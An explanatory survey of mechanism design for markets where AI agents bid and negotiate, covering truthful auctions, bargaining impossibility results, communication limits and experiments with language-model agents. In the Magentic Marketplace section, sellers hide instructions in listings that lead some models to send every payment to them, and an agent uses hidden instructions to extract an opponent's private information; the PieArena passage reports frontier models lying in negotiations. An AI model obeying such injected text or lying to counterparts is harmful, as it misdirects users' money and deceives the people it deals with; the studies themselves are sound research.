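# Algorithmic Mechanism Design for Markets of AI Agents under Computational Limits

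## Markets for AI agents and the rules that govern them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for participants who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. Familiar examples are auctions, voting systems and the procedures that assign pupils to schools. Computer scientists began algorithmic mechanism design at the end of the 1990s. It also requires that a computer be able to carry out the rules in reasonable time, and it accounts for limits on how much the participants can compute. Both fields apply to markets in which AI agents buy, sell, bid and negotiate. Here, an agent is an AI system that acts in a market for a person or firm, called its user, and the operator is whoever runs the rules.

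### Where agents trade in 2026

Shopping is the most visible use, but the sums are still small. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Agents' orders are growing quickly. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which covers merchants served by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders that week as in the previous peak season. The multiple is so large partly because agents placed few orders in 2025.

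Most of these agents face a price that a shop has already set. According to Forter, agents placed 80% of their orders in the last full week of November by operating shops' ordinary web pages, as a human customer would, and 20% through protocols built for agent purchases. In early September, the web pages accounted for only 15% of agent orders. Later that month Meta introduced Muse, an agent that works through shop pages, and by the end of November Muse placed about half of all agent orders.

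Agents also misjudge what their users want. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, on fifteen trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents did not know what to ask, for instance whether the television had to work for gaming.

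Software bidding predates language models. For years, online advertisers have set a budget and a target and let a program place the individual bids. Negotiation between agents is newer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, and the agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language for a week, with no fixed procedure and no human able to step in. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. The employees rated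 the two models' deals as equally fair. This was a pilot among volunteers from one company who had little at stake, but it suggests that users with weaker agents get worse deals in free haggling and may not notice, a problem that rules can ease.

Agent communication standards do not address this problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. In A2A, each agent publishes a card listing its skills and address, other agents send it tasks, and each task passes through states such as submitted, working and completed (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Agents can negotiate over A2A, but the specification does not define negotiation as such (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026). IBM's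 Agent Communication Protocol goes further, with message types that include propose, accept, reject and counter (*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, 2026), but these specify only the form of an offer.

Standards made for commerce have similar limits. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google launched with several retailers in January 2026, includes a step called negotiation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, shows that in this step the shop compares two lists of technical capabilities and keeps those that both sides support; the shop sets the price. Agents can sign and settle payments through another standard, AP2, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that AP2 has no means of checking the quality of what the seller delivers and no built-in way to take money back. Whether a deal is efficient, acceptable to both sides and safe from strategic lying depends on the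 mechanism that produces it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, conclude that nothing in MCP or A2A ensures these properties, since the two protocols specify how agents find each other and how messages travel.

### What a mechanism is, and what makes one good

The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) defines a mechanism as a set of messages that each participant may send and a function that turns the messages into an outcome. In a market, the outcome includes who gets what and who pays what. A shop's price tag is a very simple mechanism, with "buy" and "don't buy" as the only messages. A sealed-bid auction is a richer one, with sums of money as the messages.

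A participant's valuation is the amount of money each possible outcome is worth to it. Its gain is that value minus what it pays. Welfare is the sum of all participants' valuations of the outcome. Payments do not change welfare, because what one party pays another receives. An outcome is efficient if no other has higher welfare, and Albayaydh and Zhao measure how close a deal is to efficient by dividing its welfare by the highest possible welfare. If one bidder values a painting at 10 and another at 6, and the painting goes to the second, the result is 0.6. Welfare is the usual measure, although it does not reflect how the parties share the gains, and an operator may care more about revenue. Individual rationality is the further requirement that no participant end up worse off than if it had stayed away, since users would otherwise have good reason to keep their agents out.

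Valuations are private, so the operator has to ask for them, and participants may lie. A mechanism is truthful, or strategy-proof, if lying never pays. Write u(r, s) for a participant's gain, measured by its true valuation v, when it reports r and the others report s. Truthfulness requires

u(v, s) ≥ u(r, s) for every v, every false report r and every s.

Economists call honesty a dominant strategy in this case, since it is a best choice whatever the others do.

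The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and 6 and bid those amounts. The first bidder wins, pays 6 and gains 4. Any other bid above 6 would have won the item at the same price, and a bid below 6 would have lost it. If the rival had bid 12, an honest bid of 10 would have lost and gained nothing, while a bid of 13 would have won the item at a price of 12, a loss of 2. The bidder who values the item at 6 can't do better either, because it could win only by bidding more than 10 and paying 10. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, and an honest bid wins exactly when the item is worth the price.

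This matters a good deal to a user with a weak agent, because the agent does not need to predict what rivals will do. It does have to bid honestly, however, and the theorem establishes only that honesty is best, not that an agent will bid that way. Albayaydh and Zhao ran two language models through an auction of this kind, thirty times each. One bid its exact valuation every time. The other bid close to its valuation but matched it exactly in only one trial (3.3%). The item still went to the right bidder in every trial.

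Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker standard. A mechanism meets it if honesty gives each bidder the highest expected gain, given a known probability distribution over the others' valuations and provided that the others are honest too. Suppose the highest report wins and the winner pays half of what it reported. Two bidders each have a value between 0 and 12, with all values equally likely. A bidder with value 10 who reports r wins with probability r/12 and then gains 10 − r/2, so its expected gain is (r/12)(10 − r/2). This is 4 for a report of 8, about 4.17 for 10 and 4 for 12, and it peaks exactly at the true value. But if the bidder knew that its rival had reported 6, it would do better to lie, because a report just above 6 would win the item for about 3 instead of 5. The Bayesian guarantee therefore depends on the distribution being right and on the bidders not spying on each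 other, and both assumptions are less likely to hold when software agents gather data on their rivals.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle, which economists worked out between 1973 and 1979 by Novikov's chronology, shows that in theory a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful rules, even though they look like a narrow class. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Given any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, the operator can instead ask everyone for their valuations, work out what message each would have sent in that equilibrium, and apply the old rules to those messages. A participant who lies only causes the operator to send a message that the participant could have sent under the old mechanism and would not have gained by sending. Honesty is thus an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and when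 everyone is honest the outcome is the same as before.

The pay-half rule comes from this construction. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays its own bid, two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 12 will each bid half their value in equilibrium. If the operator halves their reports for them, they can report their true values.

The proof ignores the effort of computation and communication. It assumes that participants know their whole valuation and can send it, and that the operator can find the equilibrium strategies and carry them out for everyone. Halpern (2008), in the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, points out that a bidder in a combinatorial auction, where participants may bid on bundles, has a possible value for each of 2^m − 1 bundles of m items, which is more than a billion values for 30 items. Where these assumptions fail, the principle can fail too,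 and an auction in which bidders answer a few well-chosen questions may beat any that requires their full valuations.

### Computing time as a constraint

Computer scientists usually count a problem as feasible if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A method that needs n² steps for n bids takes 3,600 steps for 60 bids. A method that tries every subset of the bids takes 2^60 steps, or about 36 years at a billion steps a second. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many instances in practice are much easier.

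An operator who cannot find the best outcome can settle for a good one. A rule's approximation ratio is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare the rule guarantees. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

Economists had long designed mechanisms without asking how long the calculations would take. In 1999 the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen brought the two fields together in a paper called *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*. Their main example was sharing computing tasks among machines with different owners. Only the owner knows how long a machine needs for each task, and the operator wants the last task to finish as early as possible. One truthful solution is to hold a separate second-price auction for each task, which gives the task to the fastest machine and pays its owner according to the second-fastest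 time. But if one machine needs 59 minutes for each of two tasks and another needs 60, the first machine gets both and finishes after 118 minutes, while sharing the tasks would have taken 60. With n machines, the finishing time can approach n times the best possible. Nisan and Ronen also proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee better than twice the best finishing time. This limit comes from the need to keep owners honest, so more computing power for calculating the allocation would not remove it.

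They found a second difficulty, which Halpern singles out. The second-price auction belongs to a family of rules called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which pick the outcome with the highest welfare and charge each winner the loss it causes others. Finding that outcome is NP-hard even in simple settings. Replacing the exact method with a fast approximate one generally makes the mechanism no longer truthful, because a participant may gain from a false report that steers the approximate method towards a result it prefers.

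### Where computation runs short

Researchers have studied the operator's choice of outcome more than any other case. According to Halpern, deciding which bids to accept in a combinatorial auction is NP-hard, even with only two bidders whose bids take a restricted form. Halpern adds that practical methods often find good allocations anyway, and that the operator can stop them early and keep the best answer found so far.

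Computational limits constrain how agents choose strategies. In a truthful mechanism, an agent needs to know only its own valuation, which may itself be hard to work out. In other mechanisms it must also anticipate what the other agents will do, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. When the game is played for ten rounds, each player has 2^1023 strategies, a number with 308 digits. Finding an equilibrium of a general game is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Such limits sometimes lead to better outcomes. If both players can compute without limit, the only equilibrium of the repeated game is to defect in every round. Halpern reports a 1994 theorem of Christos Papadimitriou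 and Mihalis Yannakakis that if at least one player has a small enough memory, there is also an equilibrium in which both earn nearly as much as under full cooperation. Predictions that assume perfect reasoning can therefore be wrong even for agents that reason well.

The designer must also solve an optimisation problem before the market opens. Novikov formulates it as maximising some goal, such as revenue or welfare, over all mechanisms that satisfy truthfulness and individual rationality. Truthfulness alone requires a separate inequality for each combination of participant, true valuation, false report and other participants' reports. Ten participants with ten possible valuations each produce 900 billion inequalities, and in a market for many goods the number of possible valuations is enormous.

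### The order of decisions

A market builder must first decide whether to use a central mechanism, since agents that can haggle in pairs, as Anthropic's did, may not need one. If they do, the builder must decide what to ask the agents, because a full valuation is often too long to send and the agent may not know it. The builder needs to settle this before choosing a rule for winners and prices and working out how much welfare that rule gives up for speed and honesty. That loss depends on how the agents behave, so the builder also needs to predict their behavior and design incentives that still work when an agent cannot find its best strategy. If no known rule fits, a computer can search for one. The builder should then test any candidate rule with the models that will use it.

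Builders tend to address cheating by the agents or the operator last, and doing so can force them to restart the design. In the second-price auction with bids of 10 and 6, no bidder acting alone gains by lying. But if the lower bidder agrees to stay out in return for a share of the savings, the price falls from 6 to 0.

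## Whether to use a central mechanism or let agents negotiate

A market builder can choose among three broad forms. In free bargaining, agents find one another, exchange offers and settle terms in pairs. Under posted prices, one side names a price and the other accepts it or leaves. In a central mechanism, such as an auction or a matching procedure, every participant reports to an operator, who applies a fixed rule to decide who trades with whom and on what terms. A market can combine these forms, as eBay does by letting buyers haggle over some listed prices.

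### The hope that cheap bargaining is enough

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market is costly, because people have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. In 1960 he argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people with conflicting interests would reach an efficient outcome by themselves, whoever held the legal rights at the start. Economists now call this the Coase theorem. If AI agents make bargaining nearly free, a market of agents might need no central rules.

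Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine how far negotiation between agents could go. People cut negotiations short because their time is scarce. An agent mainly needs computing power, so it can start negotiations earlier, run many at once and continue them for longer. For example, it could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Agents can also ask for terms that aren't on any price list, and when they negotiate in pairs, they don't need an operator that everyone trusts.

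The same authors doubt that agents will make markets efficient on their own. When an agent can write a tailored job application at almost no cost, applicants will send many more of them, and employers will find it harder to identify the right candidate. Economists call this congestion, and it arises even though each applicant acts sensibly. Sellers may also respond to better comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between shops, though many economists had expected it to.

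Easier communication helps central mechanisms too, so it does not by itself favour bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market, each applicant applies to its favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until no rejected applicant has an employer left to try. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to their outcome, and applicants cannot gain by misstating their preferences. The procedure needs long rankings, which people find tiring to produce but agents could draw up from conversations and past choices.

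### What private values cost

Free communication would still leave each side knowing only its own valuation. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this alone prevents fully efficient bargaining. Their theorem concerns one seller who owns an item and one buyer who may want it. Each knows its own value and only the probability distribution of the other's, the two values are independent, and neither side can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions no mechanism can do all of the following:

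- bring about a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's
- make honesty an equilibrium
- leave neither side worse off, on average, than if it had stayed away
- run without money from outside

A simple case shows why. Let the item be worth s to the seller and b to the buyer, with each value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. Suppose some rule achieved every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value b would then trade whenever s was below b, which happens with probability b/12. This buyer could pose as one whose value is lower by a small amount e. It would trade on that buyer's terms, almost as often as before, and would gain e more from each trade. To keep buyers honest, the rule must therefore let a buyer's expected gain G(b) grow with its value at the rate b/12. Since no buyer may expect a loss,

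G(b) ≥ b²/24.

The average of b²/24 over all buyers is 2. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected gain must also average at least 2, so the two together must gain at least 4. The gain from trade is b − s when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and it averages only 2. An outsider would therefore need to contribute an average of at least 2 per meeting.

The theorem applies to negotiation as well as to formal mechanisms. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, however many rounds or messages it allows, produces the same outcomes as some truthful rule, and no truthful rule meets all the conditions. Agents that reason better do not avoid this problem, because an agent that reasons well on its user's behalf will see when to hide what the user would pay.

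How much is lost depends on the procedure. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, analysed one in which both sides submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's. In the example, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1 and a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 3. A buyer with value 8 then offers about 6.33 and a seller with value 6 asks for 7, so they don't trade, although any price between 6 and 8 would have suited both. They trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 3. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this case no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure has an equilibrium with greater average gains.

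| Rule, with both values spread evenly from 0 to 12 | How often they trade | Average gain from trade | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 2.00 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | 28% | 1.69 | 84% |
| A fixed price of 6 | 25% | 1.50 | 75% |
| The seller names a final price | 25% | 1.50 | 75% |

A fixed price does surprisingly well here, giving up only nine percentage points compared with the best possible bargaining. Neither side needs to strategize, since each only has to check whether the price suits it. When the seller names the price, the total gain is the same, but the seller keeps two thirds of it. These figures depend on the distribution, and a price set without knowing it can do much worse.

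Agents that disclosed their users' true values would achieve every worthwhile trade. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that each side pursues its own interest. But a user could then do better by giving their agent a false value or by switching to an agent that bluffs. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people, language models and specialised Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected, while the language models preferred cautious trades that the other side usually accepted. A user who saw those results would want the Bayesian agent, but a market full of such agents would probably lose more deals.

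### From one pair to a whole market

With more traders, a central mechanism can avoid most of the loss. Suppose four buyers value an item at 11, 9, 7 and 3, and four sellers, with one item each, value theirs at 2, 4, 6 and 10. The best outcome pairs the first three buyers with the first three sellers, for gains of 9, 5 and 1. The operator can cancel the least valuable of these trades and use its two bids as prices, so that the remaining two buyers pay 7 each and the remaining two sellers receive 6 each. Nobody who trades can influence the price they face. The buyer with value 7 could trade only by bidding above 9, and would then pay 9. The rule is therefore truthful, the operator keeps a small surplus, and the market achieves 14 of the possible 15. This simplifies a rule that the economist Preston McAfee published in 1992. It gives up at most one trade, always the least valuable, so the proportion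 lost shrinks as the market grows.

Bargaining in pairs gets harder as the market grows. A market of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. With an exchange, each agent can send its bid to one place. Computing is cheap enough to allow thousands of conversations, but the conversations depend on one another. An agent with one bicycle to sell and nine possible buyers has to decide whether to accept a fair offer or wait for a better one, while those buyers are talking to other sellers.

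Imas and Krishnan simulated a minimal version of this problem, in which each agent started with one good, wanted another and could take one action per round. In pure barter, the success rate fell below 50% once there were 8 to 12 agents. A central planner helped only slightly. IOUs did not help much either, and the agents never started using them as money, although the models described this as sensible in conversation. With an exchange where agents posted bids and offers in money, every agent got the good it wanted. A run with eight agents took 23 messages to the exchange and 23 back.

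Barter is an unusually hard test for bargaining. If the first agent wants the second's good, the second wants the third's, and so on until the last wants the first's, no two agents can make a swap that satisfies both. Some agent must accept a good it doesn't want in order to trade it on. The final version of the experiment also introduced money and a central exchange together, so their separate effects are unknown. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal had money but no exchange, and still closed 186 deals. Money alone may solve a large part of the problem, though Anthropic has no figure for how many of the 500 or more listed items could have found a willing buyer. Imas and Krishnan also assume that the exchange works perfectly, and they did not study congestion.

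### Agents that choose among many sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, comes closer to ordinary commerce. Agents acted for up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned the businesses' agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Consumer welfare was the total value of the orders minus what the customers paid.

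The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open models. When each agent received the three best-matching businesses from the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible consumer welfare. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the proprietary models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the extras, so conversation between agents did uncover useful information.

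As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not achieve better results.

Agents also favoured whichever business answered first. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time, and agents often ignored the third altogether. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a quick reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. They suspect that the bias towards first proposals explains part of the damage from longer lists, because an agent that contacts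 many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor proposal first. If real agents behave this way, a business gains more from replying faster than from improving its product.

An auction with a deadline removes this advantage because the operator compares all the bids together. A builder who prefers free negotiation could also hold back proposals until a set time.

Free text also lets sellers try to manipulate the customer's agent. Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or reviews, or hid instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two of the small models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Sellers' agents may try such tricks during a negotiation too. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, describes a study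 of more than 180,000 negotiations in which an agent used hidden instructions to try to extract private information from its opponent. A sealed bid that is a single number cannot contain such instructions.

The percentages from Magentic Marketplace measure consumer welfare, which leaves out the businesses' revenue, so they are a poor guide to total welfare. When a customer overpays for a suitable meal, consumer welfare falls but total welfare stays the same. The tested models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly, so a builder should rerun the test with current models before relying on the figures.

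### Skill and unequal agents

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured bargaining skill more directly. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. The agents could chat freely but had to make binding offers through separate commands, so a program could score every negotiation. Five frontier models played both roles against one another in 15,000 negotiations.

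The most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A seller that bargains this way can get a high price from an eager buyer and still reach a deal with a reluctant one later. The buyers that conceded quickly won the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals. Even frontier models sometimes accepted prices beyond their own limits, or made a deal when no price could have suited both sides. Software outside the model could prevent these losses in any form of market by blocking offers and acceptances beyond the user's limit.

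Training agents to bargain harder worked less well. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open Qwen3 models to imitate simulated negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the number of deals but lost some of the gains. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. If users each pay for a tougher agent, the number of deals could fall across the whole market, as it did after the imitation training.

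Other 2026 studies of newer models report mixed results. *PieArena* (2026) reports that frontier models negotiate at the level of MBA students but often lie, at rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where one seller faces many buyers, general-purpose models typically gave up value to close as many deals as they could. Models also do not seem to use the patience that Shahidi and colleagues expect of them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from three providers, the main series averaged about 3.1 rounds per negotiation, and a series with no penalty for delay averaged only 4.1.

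When agents negotiate, the more skilled ones get more of the gains. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a market four times in parallel. All agents used Claude Opus 4.5 in two runs, and in the other two each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus got better prices than Haiku both as a buyer and as a seller, and employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Sales from an Opus seller to a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus, although the items in the two groups were not necessarily the same. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was, and Haiku had initially asked for $40.

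Instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell more often or pay less when buying, and they sold for more mainly because they had asked for more. Employees also did not reliably notice which model had served them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance. People who cannot tell that their agent bargains badly have no reason to replace it, so competition between agent providers may not close the gap.

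A truthful auction narrows the gap because it does not reward haggling skill, but it cannot correct an agent's misunderstanding of its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment with books, the agents traded well, but the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their users.

### Which form suits which market

Free bargaining suits markets with varied deals that have many terms, such as supply contracts that cover quality, delivery and penalties as well as price. Auction rules for such deals are hard to write in advance, and a conversation may turn up terms that leave both sides better off. Bargaining works best with few possible partners and agents of similar skill. Even then, at a minimum, binding offers should be separate from chat, as in the Yale study, and software should enforce each user's limits. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is working on norms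 for negotiation between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

Posted prices suit standard goods sold in quantity when demand is predictable and several sellers compete. They are quick, and a user whose agent negotiates poorly pays the same as everyone else. They work badly for one-off items and when values change quickly, because nobody knows the right price. A dominant seller can set prices in its own favour, and if agents reveal too much about their users, it may charge each user a different price.

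The case for a central auction is strongest when many agents want comparable things at about the same time and differ widely in skill. Advertising space and computing capacity are examples. When money cannot decide the outcome, as in assigning pupils to schools, a matching procedure replaces the auction. A central mechanism needs enough participants to be worth running, goods that bidders can describe in a common format, and an operator they trust. With only one buyer and one seller, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem limits a central mechanism just as it limits negotiation, unless someone pays a subsidy.

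A builder can also use different forms at different stages. An auction could choose the supplier and set the price of a standard package. The buyer and supplier could then negotiate changes that both prefer, keeping the auction's terms if they fail to agree. Neither side can then lose by negotiating, and the weaker agent keeps the price set by competition. But bidders who expect a second stage may bid differently in the first, so the auction may no longer be truthful.

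## Finding out what agents and their users want

An operator can choose a good outcome only if it knows enough about what each participant values. A single number per bidder is enough when one item is for sale, but several items may require far more information because a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, two machines with a fast link between them may be worth more than twice as much as one to a firm with a large computing job, while the second machine is worth nothing to a firm whose job fits on one.

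### Why full reports are too long

Thirty items form 1,073,741,823 bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently. A computer today could send that many values, which fill about 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Working them out is harder and would take 34 years at one value per second. Each additional item doubles the number of bundles, so 60 items form more than 10^18.

An operator cannot always find the allocation with the highest welfare by asking a few well-chosen questions, even when every bidder answers honestly. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any method that always finds this allocation requires two bidders, in the worst case, to communicate at least 2^L − 1 numbers for L items, as many as one bidder's full valuation contains.

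An example with two items, A and B, shows why. Suppose the first bidder values A at 3, B at 5 and the pair at 10, while the second values A at 5, B at 7 and the pair at 10. Every allocation of both items then yields a welfare of 10. If the first bidder's value for A rises to 4 and the second bidder's value for B falls to 6, every allocation still yields 10. Suppose the bidders sent the same messages in both cases. Each bidder answers from its own valuation alone, so the messages would also be the same if one bidder had its old values and the other its new ones, and the operator would choose the same allocation. But with the new first bidder and the old second bidder, the best allocation gives A to the first and B to the second, for a welfare of 4 + 7 = 11. With the old first bidder and the new second bidder, that split yields only 3 + 6 = 9, while every other allocation yields 10. No single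 allocation is right for both pairs, so the messages must have differed. The same argument applies to any two valuations, so the exchange must be long enough to tell all of them apart.

Whatever form the messages take, they reveal a price for every bundle, and these prices may differ between bidders. At these prices, each bidder would choose the bundle it receives. This limits privacy as well as speed. In the hardest cases, the prices equal the bidders' valuations, so anyone who can read the messages learns as much as they would from a full report of those valuations.

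Settling for a worse outcome does not reduce communication much in general. With N bidders, selling everything as one lot to the highest bidder already guarantees 1/N of the best possible welfare. Nisan and Segal proved that when the bidders are few compared with the items, any better guarantee takes exponential communication. For two bidders, it takes at least 155 million bits (about 19 megabytes) with 30 items, which is manageable, and about 15 petabytes with 60. These figures are for the worst case. Nisan and Segal also constructed probability distributions for which the average communication is exponential, but they don't claim that these distributions are realistic.

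The operator needs much less communication if it knows in advance that the valuations have a simple structure, such as when the items are substitutes. Items are substitutes if raising the price of one never makes a bidder drop another. This is usually true of competing hotel rooms but not of a left and a right shoe. For substitutes, one price per item supports the best allocation, and the communication needed to find it grows only polynomially with the number of bidders and items. The operator proposes item prices and a target gain for each bidder, and any bidder that can beat its target at those prices names a bundle that does so. The operator then adjusts the prices and targets and asks again.

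The condition is easy to violate. In the slightly wider class of submodular valuations, each additional item is worth less the more a bidder already has, and finding the exact optimum again takes exponential communication. If bidders answer honestly, the operator can still get at least half of the best welfare by going through the items in a fixed order and giving each to the bidder who reports the highest additional value for it. With ten bidders and 30 items, this takes 300 numbers. When the items are identical, exact efficiency takes at least one number per unit. For any fixed level of approximation, however, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so a million units need about twice as many bits as a thousand.

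### Bidding languages

A bidding language is a format for describing a valuation without listing every bundle. Halpern points out that in every such language some valuations take exponentially long to describe, so the designer can only try to keep the descriptions of likely valuations short. In the two basic languages, OR and XOR, a bidder submits a list of bundles with a price for each. The operator may accept any number of a bidder's OR bids if their bundles do not overlap, but at most one of a bidder's XOR bids.

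Suppose an operator sells 30 hourly slots on a machine, and an agent needs any three consecutive hours, once, for a job worth 40. There are 28 such blocks, so 28 XOR bids describe the valuation exactly. OR bids cannot express that items are alternatives, so if the agent submitted the same list as OR bids, it could win ten blocks and owe up to 400 for a job worth 40. But if every hour is worth 5 to the agent regardless of what else it wins, 30 OR bids are enough. XOR bids can describe this valuation too, as they can any other, but the agent would need a separate bid for each of the roughly one billion possible bundles.

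Designers can combine the two by letting bidders add an imaginary item to several of their bids. At most one of those bids can win, because the operator can give out the imaginary item only once. Each bidder can then mark the bids that exclude one another and leave the rest as ordinary OR bids.

All these formats take up the user's time before the auction, since someone has to price bids that may never matter. An agent saves some of that work by writing out the 28 blocks after the user describes the job in a sentence. The operator sees every bid, including the losing ones, and longer lists of bids make it harder to choose the winners.

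### Value queries, demand queries and iterative auctions

The alternative is to ask bidders questions as needed. A value query is a question about what a given bundle is worth to the bidder, and a demand query is a question about which bundle the bidder would buy at given prices.

Liad Blumrosen and Noam Nisan proved that a modest number of demand queries can replace any value query, but replacing one demand query can take exponentially many value queries. Suppose an AI company can train a model on any 16 of 30 machines, or on one particular group of 15 that share a fast connection. Either option is worth 100 to the company, and any other group of 15 or fewer is worth nothing. An operator using value queries to find the special group has to go through the groups of 15 one by one, and there are 155,117,520 of them. With a demand query, the operator asks what the company would buy if each machine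 cost 1. The company names the special group, because it would gain 85 from that group and only 84 from any 16 machines.

Demand queries shift work to the agent, which has to search all its bundles for the best one at the stated prices. That search can be NP-hard when valuations are complicated. Demand queries therefore suit an agent that has plenty of computing power and already knows its user's values well. They also reveal fairly little, since an answer shows only that one bundle beats the others at those prices.

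Most iterative auctions are sequences of demand queries. The operator starts with low prices, asks what each bidder wants and raises the price of whatever too many bidders want. This uses more bits than necessary. Nisan and Segal consider a single item that each bidder values at between 1 and 2. If the price rises in steps of 0.01, ten bidders may have to say "in" or "out" a hundred times each, for a total of 1,000 bits. Sealed bids of the same precision take 7 bits each, or 70 in total.

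But bits are a poor measure of a user's effort. A user who knows only that a flight is worth between 200 and 400 must think further before submitting a precise sealed bid. In an ascending auction, the agent can stay in up to 200 and leave at 400 without consulting the user, and it needs a more precise value only for prices in between. The winner never reveals the most it would have paid. Such formats also seem easier for language models. *Engineering Simplicity* (Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports that they make mistakes in sealed second-price auctions but play better in obviously strategy-proof designs, where the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. The ascending auction for one item is the standard example.

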